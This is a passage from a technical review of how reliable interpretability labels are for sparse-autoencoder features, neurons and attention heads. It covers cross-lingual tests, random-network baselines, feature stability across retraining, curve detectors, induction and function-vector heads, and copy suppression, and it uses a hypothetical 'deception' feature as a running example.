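A label can also cover more texts than its feature responds to. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tests whether features labelled for some content stay active when that content appears in other words, another language or another alphabet. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one into the other without losing anything, so two versions of a sentence can differ only in script.

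Karne took 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts, in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote paraphrases, and native speakers checked and corrected them. Karne ran all the versions through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which SAE features were active on the last token of each sentence.

The set of active features stayed fairly similar when the script, wording or language changed. The average Jaccard index was 0.73 for the same Serbian sentence in two scripts, 0.63 for an English sentence and its paraphrase, and 0.50 for the same sentence in Serbian and Russian. It was 0.39 for an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, which share only their meaning, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences.

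To test individual features, Karne selected those that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. A language model then discarded features whose labels described the form of the text and not its content. If the feature tracks that content, it should also be active on the other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often it was silent, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

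| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% (12.4–18.6) | 16.6% (12.5–22.0) | 20.8% (15.8–27.5) | 21.3% (15.7–29.0) |
| 31 | 9.2% (7.0–11.7) | 13.7% (11.4–16.6) | 20.4% (18.2–23.4) | 22.6% (20.4–25.1) |
| 40 | 9.1% (7.7–10.5) | 15.6% (14.0–17.3) | 22.2% (19.9–24.6) | 25.9% (23.4–28.7) |
| 53 | 7.3% (5.8–9.0) | 15.4% (13.3–17.6) | 25.6% (22.1–29.6) | 34.6% (30.7–38.6) |

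Rewording an English sentence deactivated a feature in 7–15% of cases. At layer 53, the rate averaged 30.1% for the two Serbian versions, about four times the English rate. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

The fourfold gap probably overstates the difference between languages. The features were selected because they responded to the sentence in English and Russian, which favors those two languages, and Karne describes the Serbian figures as upper bounds. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because neither script was used in the selection. The miss rate for Cyrillic was about the same as for Latin at layer 16 (ratio 1.02, 0.91–1.12) but higher at layer 53 (ratio 1.35, 1.23–1.48). The smaller models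 Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-12B showed the same pattern.

Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text that were most common in training. English accounts for about 40–45% of pages in a large public collection of web text, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%. Within Serbian, Latin script is estimated to be more common than Cyrillic. Miss rates are higher for the rarer kinds of text, but Karne didn't vary the training data, so the explanation is untested.

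A miss in this study is less serious than it may sound. The study counts a feature as silent if it was active earlier in the sentence but not on the last token, and a more general feature may have taken its place. The labels also had little influence on the result, since the miss rates hardly changed when Karne put back the features whose labels described form. The study therefore mainly shows that the features are less general than they seem, and the flaw in the labels is that they omit this.

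Messick would call this construct underrepresentation. None of the 300 sentences was chosen to test deception. But an auditor who wants to rely on feature 4217 in Serbian would need evidence from Serbian texts, because a high detection score on English texts could hide this kind of failure.

### Good labels for an untrained network

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it should have few meaningful features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. They had Llama-3.1 70B label 100 features from each SAE, then scored the labels by fuzzing, the word-by-word form of the detection test.

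The trained and random networks had similar scores in many settings. Among the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced the numbers that represent each word with new random numbers each time the word appeared, and the labels then did little better than guessing.

The control suggests that random networks get good scores because they scramble an input word, such as "lamp", in much the same way each time it appears. An SAE can learn a feature for the resulting pattern, and the label "the word 'lamp'" will then predict the feature's activity very well. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* makes this argument against reading too much into the result. Features for single words are the easiest to label, and the commenter says all three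 random-network features shown in an appendix of the study were of this kind.

Heap and colleagues found evidence for the same difference when they measured, again in bits, how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. A feature that is active only on "lamp" scores 0, and one that is equally active on "lamp", "torch", "lantern" and "candle" scores 2. In the trained networks this spread increased in later layers, as we would expect if the features were becoming more abstract. In the random networks it stayed low. A feature with both a wide spread and an accurate label is a better candidate for something the network has learned, but spread alone doesn't show abstraction, since the noise control had the widest spread of all.

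The forum thread also quotes a similar experiment that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer network with random weights. The researchers could make little sense of the features they found, apart from the single-word ones, and concluded that training gives a network's activations more structure than the text alone provides. Heap and colleagues don't dispute this, but they claim that an average label score doesn't reveal the difference.

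A good label score therefore shows that a description of the text predicts when a feature is active. That can be true even in a network with no capacities, so the score is not evidence that the label names a capacity of the model. "The word 'lamp'" is an accurate label in a random network, but it describes the input. The risk is smaller for "deception" because no single word marks a lie, but a feature that responds to the word "lied" might still be labeled "deception" and score well on texts where the word is common.

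### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model but held part of the SAE at or near its random starting values. One version froze the encoder directions, and a second froze the decoder directions. A third, "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction change as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more.

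The soft-frozen version did almost as well as a fully trained SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, its labels had an average detection score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. The researchers also tested whether they could edit one fact without disturbing others, for instance by changing the model's output for Paris's country to Japan while keeping its output for the language Parisians speak as French. On this test, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.73 and the trained one 0.72.

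These results are less damaging to SAEs than they look, because the soft-frozen directions are only partly random. A cosine of 0.8 with its starting point lets a direction turn by 37 degrees. In this model's 2,304-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular concept, typically with a cosine of about 0.02. Turning it 37 degrees towards the concept would raise the cosine to about 0.6. The encoder was also free to learn, and it determines when a feature is active, which is all that a detection score measures.

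The version with a random encoder is a fairer test of labels, and it did much worse. Only about 30% of its features had labels that scored above 0.7. Both fully frozen versions also did worse than a trained SAE on editing, where they scored roughly 0.6, and on reconstruction, where they captured about 60% of the variance in the activations compared with 85%. But the differences were small on a test that used the single best feature to detect a concept such as sentiment. At one setting, the SAE with a random decoder matched the trained one at 0.70, and the one with a random encoder scored 0.65, where guessing would give 0.50. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, one will often track the concept by chance. A researcher who picks the best match and names it after the concept therefore has weak evidence that the SAE learned anything about it.

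## Do the same features return when the dictionary is retrained?

When a researcher retrains an SAE on the same activations, starting from different random numbers, the features come back in a new order, and some may not come back at all. If nothing in the new dictionary resembles feature 4217, the label "deception" may describe an accident of one training run rather than anything in the chatbot.

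### Matching two dictionaries

To compare two dictionaries, researchers usually calculate the cosine between every old decoder direction and every new one, pair up the most similar features, and count the pairs above a threshold. These cosines are invented:

| Old feature | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| percent signs | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| deception | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
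| secrecy | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| legal clauses | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The simplest rule pairs each old feature with its nearest new one, even if two old features share a match. A stricter rule uses each new feature only once and maximizes the total similarity of the pairs. "Deception" and "secrecy" are both closest to New 2, so the stricter rule pairs "deception" with New 2 and "secrecy" with New 3.

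| Threshold | Survivors, nearest match | Survivors, one-to-one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.7 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.8 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The same two dictionaries therefore share anything from a quarter to all of their features. The pairing rule matters much less in real dictionaries than in this example. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports essentially the same count with both rules. The threshold matters more. Most studies use 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, so two matched features can be far from identical, though much closer than two random directions would be.

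Some papers, including *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), ignore the sign of the cosine, so a feature could count as the return of its exact opposite. For the same reason, Bal's matching procedure paired concepts with features that never activated for them.

### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one feed-forward network in Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, 42% of features were shared. The figure was 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B. Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of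 the features in one SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

Features without a close match in the other run can still have good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. The feature it was paired with in the other run responded to fragments of words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its high score, and features that recurred in more runs did have better labels on average. But many features from a single run also scored well, so a high detection score doesn't show that a feature will return.

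The share also depends on the type of SAE. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest feature activations for each token and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty to keep most of them at zero. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between TopK SAEs than between SAEs trained with a penalty, even at the same number of active features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) matched 94% of features between penalty-trained SAEs of the same size on GPT-2 small. The difference in SAE type probably explains most of the contrast between the two papers. Paulo and Belrose also found that larger dictionaries and more active features per token lowered the overlap, and that longer training raised it.

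Two runs show only whether a feature returned once. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and calculated how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. The average was about 75%. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the dictionaries were half the size and only the decoder directions had to match. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it returns in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it returns in at most 5%. They also compared several types of SAE at similar numbers of active features:

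| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance captured | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one dictionary that must work for several values of k) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (each feature has its own learned activation threshold) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The penalty SAE is the most reliable, but it reconstructs activations least accurately. Results vary widely between models. For TopK SAEs, the share of unstable features was 0.5% at one layer of Gemma-2 2B and 46.8% at one layer of Pythia-160M with a dictionary of 65,536 features.

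Studies define "stable" differently. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a feature is stable if it returns in both of two other runs. A feature with a 75% chance of returning in each run would pass that test 56% of the time, but would almost never pass a test that required it to return in at least 95% of 95 runs.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic about what training can achieve. They argue that researchers should routinely report consistency between runs and choose their SAEs partly on that basis. They trained several types of SAE on Pythia-160M and kept the settings that made three runs agree most, without adding anything to the training objective to force agreement. For TopK SAEs, the average cosine similarity between features matched one-to-one across runs reached 0.80. This figure is not the share of features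 recovered, though 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58.

One study ranked the TopK SAE above the penalty SAE, the reverse of what the other two found. One reason may be that its penalty SAE had many rarely active features, which resembled their matches in the retrained dictionary less closely and lowered the average. The studies also used different models, data and amounts of training, so it isn't clear that either type is more reliable in general.

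Song and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on whether labels recur after retraining. They had a language model label both features in each pair, then used a second prompt to get a rating from 1 to 10 of how similar the two labels were. Features with similar directions usually got similar labels. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs around 0.1 averaged 1.7. However, each average covers only 20 pairs, and both labels came from the same procedure, so they could share the same error.

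Common features returned more reliably than rare ones. The average cosine similarity was 0.96 for the most frequently active features and 0.51 for the rarest. A broad "deception" feature might be common enough to return, but a feature for a rare kind of lie, such as falsifying safety tests, would be less likely to.

### What changes in a larger dictionary

The dictionaries compared so far were the same size. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes to test the hope that SAEs find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature divides into simpler ones).

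One test of completeness is to add features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improves, the added feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. On GPT-2 small, features tended to improve the reconstruction when their cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below about 0.7. By that standard, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE were new compared with an SAE of 768 features. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterpart had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. For Gemma 2 2B the threshold was about 0.4, so a threshold that works for one model may be wrong for another.

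Features in the larger dictionary that weren't new were often narrower versions of features in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer files as text, while a larger one had separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. A feature labelled "deception" could split in the same way into features for lies about money, lies about love affairs and false alibis.

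Larger dictionaries also combine concepts. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A large SAE can learn all nine combinations, so a blue square activates only one feature. Training rewards fewer active features, so it favours a "blue square" feature even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

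Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first to see whether real features are combinations of this kind. The second SAE broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time (guessing would give 20%). The test was fairly easy because the four wrong options were random features. The parts also captured only 55% of the variance in the directions. These results are good evidence that many features can be divided, but weaker evidence that the parts are the units used by the model under study.

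Absorption causes a different problem for labels. A dictionary may contain a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". The general feature can then stay inactive on "lion" because the specific feature's direction already includes the information that the word starts with L. This creates an exception that readers would not guess from the label "starts with L". If a dictionary had a separate feature for embezzlement, feature 4217 could stay inactive on an embezzler's lies for the same reason. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against treating an inactive feature as evidence that the information is absent. But absorption is probably not the main reason retrained dictionaries differ, because Paulo and Belrose point out that it gets worse with longer training, while agreement between runs improves.

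Zhang and Wang argue that a good dictionary needs the right number of features for the concepts at that layer. With too few, it has to merge concepts or leave some out, and with too many, it has to duplicate concepts or leave features unused. But nobody knows the right number for a real model. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the size that suits their task, so whether a model has one "deception" feature or five depends partly on that choice.

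### Does the label belong to a subspace?

Two dictionaries can have no feature in common and still describe the same thing. For example, a hypothetical model could store the time of year in a plane, with the twelve months evenly spaced around a circle. One SAE learns three directions that point to January, May and September. After retraining, it learns three that point to March, July and November in the same plane.

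Both dictionaries can rebuild every month. If January is (1, 0) and May is (−0.5, 0.87), their sum is (0.5, 0.87), which is March. But every direction in one dictionary is at least 60 degrees from every direction in the other, so the highest cosine is 0.5 and no feature passes the 0.7 threshold. A labeller might call the features in the first dictionary "midwinter", "late spring" and "early autumn", and those in the second "early spring", "midsummer" and "late autumn". All six labels would be accurate, even though none of the first dictionary's features would return in the second.

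Gerasimov and colleagues think that many unstable features arise in this way. They built artificial data from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the directions confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time. Features in the plane returned in only about 25% of runs, even though the SAEs located the plane itself fairly consistently.

They then looked for the same pattern in GPT-2. The unstable features of one SAE rarely matched those of another, but as a group they occupied much the same region of activation space. A subspace fitted to one SAE's unstable features also described those of the others well.

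This doesn't yet show that a construct such as deception belongs to a subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the region's effective dimension at 59–65% of the full space, or roughly 450 to 500 of 768 dimensions. All the unstable features share this region, which is far larger than a two-dimensional plane for the time of year. The researchers didn't divide it into small subspaces that could each have a label, and they say their results don't prove that every unstable feature has this origin.

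Many unstable features would also be poor candidates for an important construct. Their labels often described fragments of words, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, and 38.9% of them included "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable features. Stable features more often had labels about phrases or how words function in a sentence. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing groups of stable features harmed the SAE's reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features. Someone who wants to name a capacity of the model will therefore more often be dealing with a stable feature, and there is less reason to move a stable feature's label to a subspace.

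If feature 4217 turned out to be unstable, a researcher could retrain the SAE several times, collect the features that respond to the same texts, and check whether they always lie in the same small subspace. If they do, "deception" is a better name for the subspace than for any one feature. The auditor would then measure how much of the chatbot's activation lies in the subspace, a measurement that doesn't depend on how a particular dictionary divides the subspace into features. The original feature would need a narrower label, perhaps "lies about money", with a note that it comes from one dictionary.

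A label for a subspace needs stricter tests, though. Each added dimension makes the subspace more likely to pick up something that merely accompanies deception, such as legal vocabulary. With enough dimensions, it would respond to almost any text.

### Directions that recur in other models

The model being studied can also change. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared 45 language, vision and combined models using word directions rather than SAE features. For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They then used some of the words to fit a rotation from one model's directions to another's, and tested it on words they had left out.

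In one test, researchers took the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" directions in Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained only on text, and rotated it into Qwen3-VL-2B, which also processes images. Adding the result to Qwen's representation of a dog photograph changed the model's answer from "dog" to "elephant". Rotated directions also worked in image classifiers never trained on text. Between language models, a rotation achieved 92% of the steering effect of the best unrestricted linear map.

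These results suggest that different models arrange words in a similar pattern. This is more encouraging than Sadeghi and Becker's transfers of truthfulness and sentiment, in which the steering directions often lost much of their effect. But Murphy and Brostow defined each direction by the word it promotes, so the names in their study were never in doubt. Their direction for "deception" makes a model more likely to write that word, but it doesn't necessarily make the model deceive anyone, and it isn't necessarily active when the model does.

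### Why a feature can return with the wrong label

A feature can recur because of how researchers train SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, started from the same random numbers. An earlier study had matched features between neighbouring layers in that collection, and some of the agreement it found may come from this shared starting point. In an extreme case, if a researcher fixed all the decoder directions in advance, they would all return in every run even though the SAE had learned none of them.

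A feature's return under different starting numbers is evidence of reliability but not of validity, because changing those numbers doesn't remove every artefact. If training favours a single "blue square" feature over separate features for colour and shape, it may do so in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues also gave all their SAEs the same training texts in the same order, so a feature that depends on a quirk of those texts could return 95 times out of 95.

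A low match rate between runs is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the dictionary is too large rather than that its features are false. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on artificial data made from 80 known directions. The SAEs recovered the true directions with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs agreed with each other at only 0.77 because the 80 spare features differed between runs.

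Recurrence is still a useful check because it can reveal problems that label scores don't. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many labels still had high detection scores, as Heap and colleagues had found with other models, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

Two features with matching directions may also differ in what they do. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes ablating both features in a matched pair and comparing the effects on the model's output. In the vision model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this test rose between layers 6 and 11. The study does not establish whether a feature that passes also keeps its name in the second dictionary, but suggests that more detailed annotations of the parts and textures in images could help answer this.

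## Do the names of neurons and attention heads survive further tests?

Neurons and attention heads are parts of the model itself, so retraining an SAE can't make them disappear. Researchers have also tested a few of them far more thoroughly than any automatically labelled feature. The curve detectors, a family of neurons, have kept their name, but later studies renamed some well-known attention heads. Other well-known heads kept their names, but later studies no longer credit them with the role that had made them interesting.

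### Curve detectors

InceptionV1 is a neural network that sorts photographs into categories, such as breeds of dog. Ten neurons in 3b, a fairly early layer, appear to respond to curved lines, each at a different angle. Cammarata and colleagues chose them as a test case in *Curve Detectors* (2020) because researchers disagreed about whether neurons have meanings that people can put into words. Nobody trained the network to find curves, so if these neurons detect them, they do so as a by-product of learning to classify photographs.

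In a companion article, *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give seven kinds of evidence for the name. Each could have turned out differently:

| Evidence | Result that would have counted against the name |
|---|---|
| Images generated to activate the neuron as strongly as possible | No curves, or curves mixed with something unrelated |
| Photographs that activate it to different degrees | Strong activation without a curve |
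| Drawn curves of different angles, radii and colours | Indifference to angle, or dependence on colour |
| Photographs rotated step by step | No handover from one neuron to the next as the angle changes |
| The weights that feed into the neuron | Weights that could not combine into a curve detector |
| The later neurons that use it | Uses that have nothing to do with curves |
| A substitute with weights set by hand | Different responses from the original |

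Neuron 379 of layer 3b shows why photographs alone are not enough to name a neuron. Many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks, so a labeller who saw only these might have written "clocks". Cammarata and colleagues traced the activation back to the previous layer and found that it came from the curves in the images. They also drew simple curves, some of which raised the neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. To test near misses, they drew angles made of two straight lines. These activated the neuron less strongly, but the activation grew as they rounded off the corner.

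Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how active the neuron was. Images that activated it strongly nearly always contained a suitable curve. But strong activation is rare, and most images in the full collection that he would class as curves appear to activate the neuron weakly or not at all. When the researchers weighted images by activation, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They attributed the rest mainly to labelling errors and noisy images, because tracing the activation revealed faint curves in many images he had classed as unrelated.

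This is plausible, and people came to trust thermometers over their sense of touch in a similar way. But it also makes the name harder to refute, because any image in which the human saw no curve may contain one they missed. The drawn curves are better evidence, because the person who draws a curve knows it is there.

The seven kinds of evidence are only partly independent. Four of them vary the image and record the same neuron's activity, so they are fairly similar methods in Campbell and Fiske's terms, but they compensate for each other's weaknesses. Generated images may be unlike anything the network normally processes, photographs contain objects such as clocks, and drawings are simpler than real scenes. Reading the weights is the most different method because it needs no images. The hand-made substitute depends on that reading being correct, and the evidence from later neurons depends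 on the names of those neurons, which researchers had to establish in much the same ways. A single team did most of the work. Still, the evidence from weights agreed with the evidence from images when it could have contradicted it.

The concept also made the label easier to test, because anyone can vary a curve's angle and radius to draw thousands of examples and near misses and know the right answer for each. Cammarata and colleagues report finding curve neurons in every vision model they had explored in detail, which few other labels can match. Even so, "curve detector" doesn't describe these neurons precisely. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations. InceptionV1 also has curve neurons in four successive layers, and some of the earlier ones respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, unlike those in layer 3b.

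### Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the main source of in-context learning in large language models. They had causal evidence for small models made only of attention layers, but mostly correlational evidence for larger ones. They measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Loss is higher when the model predicts a token badly, so a large drop between the two suggests that the model is making good use of the earlier text.

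Olsson and colleagues found that ablating most of the other heads seemed to increase in-context learning by this measure. Their explanation is that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or from the earlier text. When ablation damages the general knowledge, the earlier text makes a difference for more tokens, so the score rises even though the model has become worse.

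Many researchers instead use "in-context learning" to mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model should answer "dirty". In 2023, two groups found that certain attention heads produce a function vector, a compact summary of such a task. Adding the vector for this task to a model's activations can make the model give opposites without any examples.

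To find these function-vector heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the prompt so that the examples no longer follow a rule. They then replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and record how much the probability of the right answer rises. If it rises from 0.05 to 0.20, for instance, the head's function-vector score is 0.15.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five.

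These figures make the two kinds of head look more separate than they are. Four of the models have fewer than 150 heads, so each set contains three heads at most, and an overlap of zero is unsurprising. In a model with 1,024 heads, each set has about 20, and two sets of that size chosen at random would share 0.4 heads on average. The two scores are correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so many of them would also have counted as induction heads if the cutoff had been the top 10%.

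Because of this correlation, ablating the top induction heads also removes some heads that do function-vector work. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations while sparing the top 2% of the other kind. They measured both accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt and the loss measure that Olsson and colleagues had used:

| Heads removed | Accuracy on tasks learned from examples | Drop in loss between tokens 50 and 500 |
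|---|---|---|
| Induction heads only | Little effect, similar to removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | The larger effect in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrows with size |
| Function-vector heads only | Substantial damage, with a gap that widens with size | The smaller effect |

The two measures of in-context learning therefore depend on different heads, and treating them as the same was a jingle fallacy. Yin and Steinhardt consider this the main reason their conclusion differs from that of earlier work. Scale also matters, because in the smallest model both kinds of head had similar effects on accuracy.

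The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect. The researchers selected them for their causal effect on tasks with examples, but selected induction heads for where they attend in random text, so the function-vector heads would be expected to have a larger effect. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for selecting and testing the heads, which rules out heads that help only with the selection tasks but doesn't remove this advantage. The result for induction heads doesn't depend on the advantage, though, because removing them did no more damage than removing random heads.

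"Induction head" is still an accurate name for what these heads do with repeated sequences. But further tests contradicted the claim that they are mainly responsible for learning from examples, at least in the larger models.

The correct name for a head can also change during training. In seven models for which Yin and Steinhardt had intermediate versions, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never observed the reverse. Researchers who labelled such a head early in training would have given it a different name from those who labelled it at the end, and both names could have been correct.

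Yin and Steinhardt suggest two explanations. Induction may be a simple early version of the function-vector mechanism, which later replaces it, but some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, function-vector heads may combine induction with something else, and their induction scores may fall as they take on more functions. In that case, function-vector heads with low induction scores should matter less, yet removing them still hurt performance substantially.

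### Causing an answer and representing a concept

The term "function vector" suggests that these heads carry the task itself, such as "give the opposite". If so, a head should produce much the same output for a task however the prompt presents it. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested this on two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models with seven relations, including opposites, synonyms and plurals. It presented each relation as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when they came from different formats, such as open questions and multiple choice.

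The researchers then searched for heads that do represent a relation consistently. They compared each head's outputs for every pair of prompts in a set of 1,050 and scored the head highly if prompts about the same relation produced similar outputs regardless of format. They called the summed output of the highest-scoring heads a concept vector.

In all four models, the five heads that ranked highest by this score were all different from the five with the largest causal effects. The top 20 in each ranking shared between zero and four heads. The two rankings were still somewhat related. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, the top 100 in each ranking shared 28 heads, when about ten would be expected by chance. Patching only between prompts of the same format might have missed the concept heads, so the researchers also patched from open questions into multiple choice. They still found the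 function-vector heads and not the concept heads.

One of their examples shows the practical difference. A prompt contains some pairs of opposites, followed by some English words with French translations, and ends with "salty →". Without intervention, Llama 3.1 70B gives a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The researchers added vectors for "opposite" taken from each of the three formats:

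| Format that supplied the vector | Largest rise with the function vector | Largest rise with the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", 56 points | "sweet", 49 points |
| Open questions in French | "su", the start of a French opposite, 31 points | "sweet", 54 points |
| Multiple choice in English | an opening bracket, 53 points | "sweet", 35 points |

Function vectors carry the relation together with the language and layout of the prompts they came from. Across all the tests, they had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. Concept vectors also kept some information about format, so they are only relatively abstract.

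A researcher looking for "the antonym heads" will therefore find one set by testing which heads produce the answer and a mostly different set by testing which heads represent the relation. The two methods clearly fail to find the same components for one label. But neither set is an artefact, since both can steer the model. The label is too short to specify which property the researcher tested.

### From "negative name mover" to copy suppression

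Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that introduce two people and break off just before naming the one who receives something. If John and Mary go shopping and Mary hands over some milk, the right answer is "John". Some attention heads, which they called name movers, copy "John" to the output. A few others, which they called negative name movers, lower the probability of "John". It was not clear why a model would have heads that make the correct answer less likely.

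McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined one of them, head 7 in layer 10, on a large collection of ordinary web text. They found that it does something more general, in three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of "love".
3. It lowers the probability of "love", which leaves more for other words, such as "war".

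In Wang and colleagues' sentences, the word that the model is about to copy is always the correct name, so the head seemed to suppress correct names. Their label was true of those sentences but covered only a small part of what the head does. Messick would call this construct underrepresentation.

The same head also had the highest score in the model for anti-induction, a behaviour that Olsson and colleagues had described. Anti-induction heads do the opposite of induction heads by lowering the probability of the token that followed the current one earlier in the text. "Negative name mover" and "anti-induction head" were thus two names for one behaviour, at least in this head, which is an example of the jangle fallacy. In several models, McDougall and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two scores across heads with positive scores for both.

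To estimate how much of the head's work the new name covers, McDougall and colleagues removed everything from its output except copy suppression. They measured how far this moved the model's predictions, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They then compared the result with removing the head's direct effect altogether:

effect explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression left) / (divergence with the effect removed)

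With invented divergences of 0.023 and 0.100, this would be 1 − 0.023/0.100 = 77%. The actual result was 76.9%.

Copy suppression accounted for 82% of the head's average effect on the model's loss, but only 45% when the researchers measured the size of each change regardless of whether it helped or hurt. Copy suppression therefore explains the head's overall usefulness better than its effect on particular tokens. The same kinds of partial removal preserved more than half the effect of many other heads, so that level, rather than zero, is the right baseline for the 76.9% figure. No other head in the last three layers scored as high on the full procedure.

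The result was less favourable in a stricter test, in which McDougall and colleagues recalculated the head's attention using only the words the model was already predicting. This preserved 25% of the effect, or 61% after they included related words and fitted a correction for each token. Some other information must also guide the head's attention, and they say they don't know what it is.

Even "copy suppression" is slightly too narrow. The head often lowers the probability of a related word the most, such as "prison" when the earlier word was "prisons", and it suppresses function words such as "of" and "the" much less. McDougall and colleagues therefore suggest that "semantic copy suppression" might be a better description.

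The redescription also explains some of the backup effects that complicate ablation. When researchers ablate the name movers, the model no longer makes an early prediction of "John", so the copy suppression heads have less to suppress, which partly makes up for the loss. McDougall and colleagues estimate that two of these heads account for 39% of this self-repair in Wang and colleagues' task.

### A previous-token head on ordinary text

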